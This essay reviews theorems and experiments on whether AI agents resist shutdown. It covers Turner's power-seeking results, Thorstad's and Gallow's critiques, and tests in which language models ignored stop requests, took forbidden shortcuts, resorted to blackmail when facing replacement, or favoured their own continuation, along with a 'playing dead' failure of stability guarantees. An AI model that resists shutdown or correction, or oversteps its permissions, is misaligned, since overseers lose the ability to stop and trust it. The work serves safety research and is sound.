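At γ = 0.8, only resting states within eight steps pass the test. If 12 of a robot's 99 resting states are that close, the theorem guarantees that 12/13 of its possible goals, or about 92 per cent, lead it to avoid shutdown. At γ = 0.99, every resting state within 459 steps passes. The proof depends on the shutdown state giving reward only once. If it gave reward at every step, V would have to be more than 1/(1 − γ), which is impossible.

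Krakovna and Kramar call their other assumptions simplifying too: the environment has finitely many states, no reward is negative, and the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it knows from training. The swapped goal must also still be compatible with training, which they treat as obvious. The goal might not be compatible if an action the agent never tried leads to the new states. Suppose a robot always turned left at a junction during training, and turning right leads to the new situation. If the swap lets the robot collect a large reward there many times, turning right may become the better choice, and the new goal would no longer fit how the robot behaved in training.

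The hardest assumption to defend is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible ones. The CoinRun agent kept pursuing the end of the level, a feature that had coincided with reward in training, rather than acquiring a separate random reward for every new state. A robot that learns to value coffee in this way would give the same reward to every new state without coffee, so swapping the rewards of any two of those states would leave its reward function unchanged.

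### Dreamland

Another problem is that the count depends on how finely the map divides up the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state in the two-room example with a large region he calls Dreamland, whose states are harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other, but it can never leave.

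If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room. The theorem that ranked right above left then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as entering either room, at every discount factor. With 900 states in Dreamland and 99 other resting states, an average-optimal agent ends up in Dreamland for about 90 per cent of reward functions, compared with the earlier figure of 1 per cent.

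Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the argument with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger is easily fixed by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but defenders who give it must give up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unlikely.

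The second answer is still better, because real goals usually depend on a few features of the world. A robot that wants coffee on the table gives all 900 dream states the same reward, so they don't make Dreamland more appealing, and telling the robot about them would not make it safe.

But the same reasoning applies outside Dreamland. If the 99 other resting states differ only in where the robot stands, the coffee goal only separates those with coffee from those without, and shutting down before the delivery is as good as any state without coffee. To restore the majority, a defender has to argue that the outside world varies in more of the ways goals are likely to be about than the inside of an isolated machine does. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals agents have, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

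### Whether other goals could easily have come about

Thorstad also asks why anyone should care what an agent would do if its rewards were rearranged. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3, the two spots on the left at 2 and the two on the right at 1. This agent shuts down because it acts on the values it has, even though many rearrangements of those values would make it do something else.

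The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the rearranged goals. Thorstad doubts this for agents that can learn values and have had reasonable training. He compares such an agent to himself, deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values he puts on these outcomes would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he avoids robbery by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favor crime, without making him much more likely to be a criminal.

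In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his argument, Thorstad (2024) says we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. A theorem that assumes nothing about those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgement.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking when the conditions of their theorems hold. But they add that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. In a footnote, they note that their definition of "most" gives every rearrangement equal weight, although designers may be more likely to specify some than others. They reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

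How much the count matters therefore depends on how designers fail. Suppose they make shutdown the highest-reward outcome for 90 per cent of the agents they build, and the rest get random rewards over 100 resting states, one of which is shutdown. Shutdown is then best for about 90.1 per cent of the agents, and the count describes only the failures. If the same flaw in training produces the same wrong goal each time, the failures aren't random and the count doesn't describe them either, so all or none of them might resist shutdown.

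*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) offers a better reply to the objection that real agents are not optimal. It extends the theorems to a wide range of "retargetable" decision procedures, roughly those that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their parameters. Turner argues that useful training processes are often retargetable, since developers want to be able to train for different tasks. He also gives lower bounds on the size of the majority, and these bounds grow with the amount of power at stake. But the results are still based on counting parameter settings, which designers don't choose at random.

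Avoiding shutdown also does not imply doing serious harm. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that an agent can want to keep its options open without being willing to do whatever that takes. Of the four claims, the theorems generalise the value claim, but they generalise the prevention claim only where prevention has no lasting drawback.

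### Gallow's random desires

Even if an agent's goals were random, it might not favour its own survival. In the philosophy paper *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and uses decision theory to work out what they would make it rational to do. He makes fewer assumptions about goals than Turner and colleagues. He gives each complete way the world could go its own value, so the agent may care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. The values are independent, and their distributions are symmetrical around the same average.

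Gallow starts from the idea that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing, a gap similar to the one between the value claim and the prevention claim. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

In a one-off decision, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse. This holds for any two acts, including one that would destroy the agent. With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to come out best, but each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance, which is 25 per cent for three acts. Gallow finds three biases that remain even when desires are random:

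- The agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. This result assumes that the random values follow a normal distribution.
- In many decisions, it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them.
- It is more likely to choose acts that may give it more choices later.

The last of these is close to Turner and colleagues' result. In Gallow's example, an agent is offered a different prize each day. It can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and the agent knows them all in advance, the first is the best only one time in ten, so the agent waits on the first day 90 per cent of the time. This is compatible with his result about pairs of acts, because the first prize has an even chance of beating any one later prize but rarely beats all nine.

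However, the option that leaves an agent more choices later can also be the one that risks its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same decision again. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if its desires are random, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

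In a simpler version, the safe option leads to one outcome, while surviving a single round lets the agent choose the best of nine others. If the values of all the outcomes, including death, are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that playing is the better choice is 1/6 × 0.5 + 5/6 × 0.9, or about 83 per cent.

Gallow concludes that if an agent's desires are random, we should not think it more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival. This doesn't contradict Corollary 6.14, which concerns a choice between certain shutdown and a larger set of outcomes. The bias towards more choices favours staying on in that case but favours risking death in the roulette game. Whether random goals favour survival therefore depends on the decision the agent faces, and Gallow knows of no natural way to say how likely each kind of decision is.

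The result also depends on the distribution from which Gallow samples desires. In an online discussion of a draft, he said this was the place to object and asked critics which distribution they would use instead. He added that he had no idea which of the biases he describes would be strongest in a particular decision.

Gallow finds the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of common intermediate goals. If Gallow is right, an agent with random desires may resist a shutdown that is meant to change them. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-authored by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

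## Check the verdict against trained language models

Counting goals does not show which goals a trained system has. Language models partly get around this problem because a researcher can give a model a task in a prompt and then change it. If a model resists shutdown only because it has a task to finish, changing the task should change how it responds to shutdown.

### What the bottleneck argument predicts

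Suppose a model is fixing a bug when its operator tells it to stop. If the model's goal is to fix the bug, it should resist more often before it submits the fix than afterward. It should also resist less if a capable successor will finish the job, or if a fix delivered after the current session no longer counts.

How much resistance to expect at each stage of a task depends on what resisting achieves. The errand robot could disable its switch for good, which was worth little when it had almost finished. A model that ignores a request to stop may gain only a little time before its operator cuts the power. If it has a 50 per cent chance of staying on for each further step, ignoring the request gives it a 50 per cent chance of finishing when one step is left, but only about 3 per cent when five are left. Resistance could therefore rise as the model nears the end of its task and disappear once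 it has finished, so the clearest comparison is between an almost finished task and a finished one.

A model that valued survival for its own sake would have a reason to resist in all these cases, even if it had no work left.

### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which the models requested one at a time with a command. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

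The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when they were not instructed to allow it. All three date from 2025 and have successors, so these rates do not describe current systems.

An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent in o3 and 0 in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the prompt made clear that Grok 4 should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, the rate was still 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

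These results fit the bottleneck argument but do not test it well, because every model still had problems to solve when the warning came. The instructions also change the goal. Suppose finishing the problems is worth 1 to a model and obeying the shutdown instruction is worth w. If resisting guarantees that it can finish, the model resists when w is below 1 and complies when w is above 1. A stronger instruction may raise w, but the model still has to stay on to finish.

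Thorstad cautions against drawing large conclusions from the study because it covers one task, in which the models could not cause significant harm, and because most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which already had a reputation for unusually high safety risks. However, Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance only in runs with an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, all three models resisted in most runs.

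### An interrupted task or a drive to survive

Thorstad also cites a reanalysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, another 2025 model, with 1,000 runs for each version. They used a stricter measure than Schlatter and colleagues, counting any response other than accepting shutdown immediately as non-compliance, even an attempt to save finished answers.

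| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

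OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run of the last three versions, with 500 runs each.

The last row comes closest to testing the bottleneck explanation directly. The instructions give shutdown no special priority, but the model has no work left and accepts shutdown every time. A survival drive strong enough to affect behaviour should have appeared here too. With no refusals in 1,000 runs, the true refusal rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent.

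The replacement result shows only that the threat of replacement did not bring resistance back. It does not show that a successor removes a model's reason to resist, because the priority instruction had already raised compliance to 100 per cent and a successor could not raise it.

The DeepMind team also read Gemini's written reasoning, which often treated the warning as part of a puzzle and raised the possibility that the real test was to finish the maths despite it. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival. Palisade had tried its own clearer instructions and had not eliminated resistance. When the DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording in their version of the experiment, it again worked less well than the DeepMind wording.

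In the online discussion of these results, one author distinguished two explanations for resistance to shutdown. A model may resist because shutdown would interrupt the task it has just received, which he called narrow instrumental convergence. Or training may have given it a general tendency to preserve itself in any context, even if instructions can override that tendency. He thought the narrow explanation was enough to account for the results.

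A commenter replied that the narrow explanation describes the original worry. If a model works out in each new session that staying on helps with its current task, it will avoid shutdown across many tasks without any lasting wish to survive. The commenter also expected that developers would be unable to add an instruction against every harmful shortcut, and that training on longer tasks would make this reasoning more common.

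Their disagreement is partly about how much control a prompt gives. The author argued that if people can set a model's goal for each session, they can also tell it that accepting shutdown always comes first. He was more worried about goals from training that persist regardless of the prompt. The maths experiment cannot settle this, because its prompts supplied the goal. Another commenter suggested fine-tuning a model to have a goal and then making that goal conflict with shutdown. One of the authors agreed that resistance would probably be stronger in such a test.

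### Stop requests during ordinary programming work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on recordings of programming work. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers cut each recording at a chosen point, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. The researchers ran 63,000 tests, covering every combination of seven models, 150 recordings, six kinds of request and ten cut points.

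The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model postponed, refused or carried on working.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are far below those in the maths experiment, but the comparison does not show that models have improved by that much. The tasks and scoring differ, and a direct request from a verified operator is much clearer than a warning in the middle of a quiz.

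A separate model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason they gave. The main categories, as percentages of those responses, were:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The task is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| Agrees to stop, but selects "postpone" | 1.8 | 0 | 18.5 |
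| No reason | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |

The first two are the reasons we would expect from the bottleneck argument. Together they account for 26 to 34 per cent of non-compliance, or at most about 1 per cent of all responses in any of the three settings. A model's stated reason may not be the cause of its behaviour, and more than half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason.

Doubt about the sender explains only some of the rest. In less than 1 per cent of all responses in each setting, some models carried on even after the signature check had confirmed the request. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished fix.

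In an earlier set of runs without the signature check, Qwen did not comply 47.5% of the time on Terminal-Bench, and Fable 5 did not comply 23% of the time. This is not necessarily bad, because an agent that obeys any text telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 stopped in one.

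Differences in compliance between types of request give some support to the value claim. Models complied most often when told that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes, even though this message did not order them to stop. On SWE-chat, non-compliance was 0.3 per cent after a cancellation and 2.7 per cent after a direct order. But it was only 0.4 per cent when the reason given was an emergency halt from a human overseer, even though the work might still have been wanted. Authority may therefore matter as much as the value of the remaining work.

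Non-compliance also varied with where the request appeared in the recording, but the pattern differed between datasets. On SWE-bench it rose from 0.3 per cent near the start to 1.2 per cent near the end, where more responses mentioned being nearly finished. This fits the case in which a model can gain only a little time. On Terminal-Bench it peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. Qwen's rate fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, largely because it called fewer requests suspicious. SWE-chat showed no clear trend. Biyani and colleagues warn that position in a recording does not measure how much work is left, so none of these patterns is a clean test.

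The study also measures compliance after a request but not attempts to prevent the request, so a model that persuaded its operator never to ask would get a perfect score. Because the prompts or recordings supplied the tasks, the results do not show how a model would behave if training had given it a harmful goal of its own.

### When a forbidden action is the only route

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) varied necessity more directly. It gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to finish and submit analyses before its machine went out of service. Other tasks concerned budgets or computing quotas, so the overall figures are not rates of shutdown resistance.

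The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Each version of the tasks had 210 runs:

| Version | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Policy forbids a useful shortcut; official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes | 1.9% |
| Policy permits a useful shortcut | 8.1% |
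| Policy permits a useless shortcut | 0.5% |
| Policy forbids a useful shortcut; official route blocked | 17.6% |

When the official route was blocked, the forbidden action became a bottleneck for the task, and models took it about nine times as often. They also rarely used a permitted shortcut that did not help. Both results suggest the models respond to what an action achieves. Even so, they kept to the policy in more than four fifths of the blocked runs. GPT-5.5, for example, reported a budget shortfall and left its task unfinished.

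Raising the stakes had no measurable effect. In the errand model, the robot would give up more to finish when the reward is larger, so a simple maximiser should have taken the shortcut more often. Perhaps describing a task as critical does not change how strongly a model pursues it, or perhaps the policy worked as a firm limit. Each version produced only four shortcuts in 210 runs, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

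### Replacement by another model

The effect of a successor is harder to measure because a threat of replacement can also change the role a model infers it is playing. In an early and widely reported test from 2025, Claude Opus 4 played an office assistant facing replacement and resorted to blackmail 84 per cent of the time, according to Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail*. The scenario deliberately left the model few options, so the figure does not show how often it would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

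In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to recommend whether to replace an AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered 1,000 such questions twice, once in the role of the present system and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted the cases in which a model, given the same test scores both times, recommended keeping the present system when it was in that system's role and replacing it when it was in the replacement's.

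This happened in 3.5 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20.3 per cent for GPT-5.1, 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast. Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40 per cent. All of these models now have successors.

The bottleneck argument does not explain these answers, because the models had no unfinished task and the replacement would do the same work better. A general preference for survival could explain them, but so could a habit of arguing for whichever side the prompt assigns. To check, Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the systems as outsiders. For the models with the highest rates, the outside judgement agreed much more with the replacement's answer than with the present system's. This suggests that the bias came mainly from the role of the system facing replacement, but a model could still be acting out that role rather than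 revealing its own preference.

The rate depended somewhat on the model's relationship to its successor. For the standard version of Qwen3-30B, it fell from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent when the prompt described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, and rose to 81.4 per cent when the prompt mentioned a competitor. We would expect these changes if the model preferred a successor that shared its goals, but the prompt never specified those goals. The rate for a reasoning version of the model fell further, from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent, but its baseline varied so much between runs that the size of the effect is uncertain.

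A low rate does not always show good judgement either. With real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores.

Potter and colleagues tested whether models protect other models from shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe this work as using specialised pressure on the models. Protecting another model would not follow from a model's own need to stay on, but it could follow from the bottleneck argument if the task depended on the other model. A test would therefore have to vary that dependence.

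UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that such evidence comes from researchers deliberately searching for worrying behaviour, so it remains unclear how often the behaviour occurs in normal use. Misunderstandings and conflicting instructions can also cause it in a model that has no goals at odds with what people want.

### Whether acceptance survives small changes

A model that accepts shutdown during testing may meet a slightly different situation after release. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* examines how different that situation can be before the model stops accepting shutdown. It covers two cases, and in both, only states the model cannot leave count as shutdown.

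In the first, the agent's policy is close to optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. By the theorem, every policy within ε/2 of optimal in a sufficiently similar MDP reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average. Two MDPs are similar here if their states give similar rewards and lead to similar futures.

The theorem also requires that no other state closely resembles shutdown. Suppose a robot's off switch works properly in one building, but in another it puts the robot in standby, from which it restarts with a probability of 0.001 per step. Standby gives almost the same reward as shutdown and lasts 1,000 steps on average, so someone watching for an hour might see no difference. But the robot never truly shuts down in the second building, so an arbitrarily small change is enough to break the guarantee.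 The paper calls this "playing dead". In its construction, every move that used to lead to shutdown leads to the false version instead, so the guarantee fails even if the agent doesn't choose to deceive.

The theorem guarantees less than its name suggests, even when it applies. A robot with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down at every step reaches an off state within 1,000 steps on average. It therefore counts as safe for N = 1,000, even if it resists every shutdown request until it breaks down. The paper acknowledges this and warns that the permitted change may be too small to be useful.

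The second case is closer to a language model, because it needs no reward function. The model's policy is fixed, and each state includes an embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents its input. The theorem limits how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall after a small enough change in the inputs or in what follows each output. For a single shutdown state, the limit on the fall per unit of change is

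1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

where λ describes how slowly the process moves towards shutdown. In the simplest case, λ is the chance that the model is still running after each step.

If λ = 0.9, the model runs for ten steps on average and the limit is 110, so a change of size 0.0001 can lower the probability of shutdown by at most about 1.1 percentage points. If λ = 0.99, the model runs for 100 steps on average and the limit is 10,100, so the theorem allows the same change to reduce that probability to zero. The guarantee is therefore weakest for agents that work for a long time, which also have the most to lose from an interruption.

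Neither theorem covers the differences between most of the tests above. Removing the signature check raised Fable 5's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench from 0 to 23 per cent, but the removal changed both the instructions and the available actions, and nobody has shown that this change was small in the theorem's sense. Developers therefore still need to test whether models accept shutdown in each new kind of setting.

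### An experiment that varies one thing at a time

A direct test of the bottleneck explanation would keep the task and the verified stop request the same and vary only the three conditions that should matter according to the argument. The task could be to repair a program and submit the result.

- **Remaining work:** the request arrives ten steps before the end, one step before the end, or after the model has submitted the repair.
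- **Successor:** nobody will continue the work, a capable model will finish the same repair from the saved files, or an equally capable model will use the files for something else.
- **Deadline:** the repair still counts if it arrives later, or the deadline has already passed.

Each condition should vary while the other two stay fixed. The main explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | One step left → finished | No successor → successor with the same goal | Late work counts → deadline passed |
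|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown would interrupt the task | Resistance disappears | Resistance falls | Resistance disappears |
| The model values survival in itself | No change | No change | No change |
| The model doubts the request is real | No change | No change | No change |

The successor with a different goal helps separate the effect of shared goals from the effect of capability. If resistance falls just as much for that successor, the model is not protecting the repair. A model trained to be neutral about run length should not give up any quality to avoid an early stop in any of these conditions.

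It would be harder to tell whether a model resists being stopped because its instructions conflict or because its task is unfinished, since finishing the task also removes the conflict. The experiment should therefore repeat every condition with and without a sentence saying that stopping takes priority. If resistance depends on remaining work only when that sentence is missing, the prompt can control the behaviour. If it also does so when the sentence is present, the unfinished task still affects resistance despite a clear instruction.

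Existing studies supply parts of this design. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) sends a halt after the first or second command of a server check, and also runs the check without a halt to confirm that the agent would otherwise finish. But the halt always comes while work remains, so the study has no finished-task condition. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh warn in *how to design environments for understanding model motives* that many motives can lead to the same action and that test environments can easily seem contrived. Using recordings of real work would help make the environments seem less contrived.

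The experiment would also need many runs, because current models rarely resist a verified request. The average rate on SWE-chat is 1.4 per cent, and researchers would need about 3,300 independent runs in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to half that rate. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench is 11.7 per cent, so about 360 runs in each condition would be enough to detect a fall by half. Researchers should also give the model a chance to influence whether the operator sends the request at all, and record whether it does so separately from whether it stops when asked, since a model could do one and not the other.
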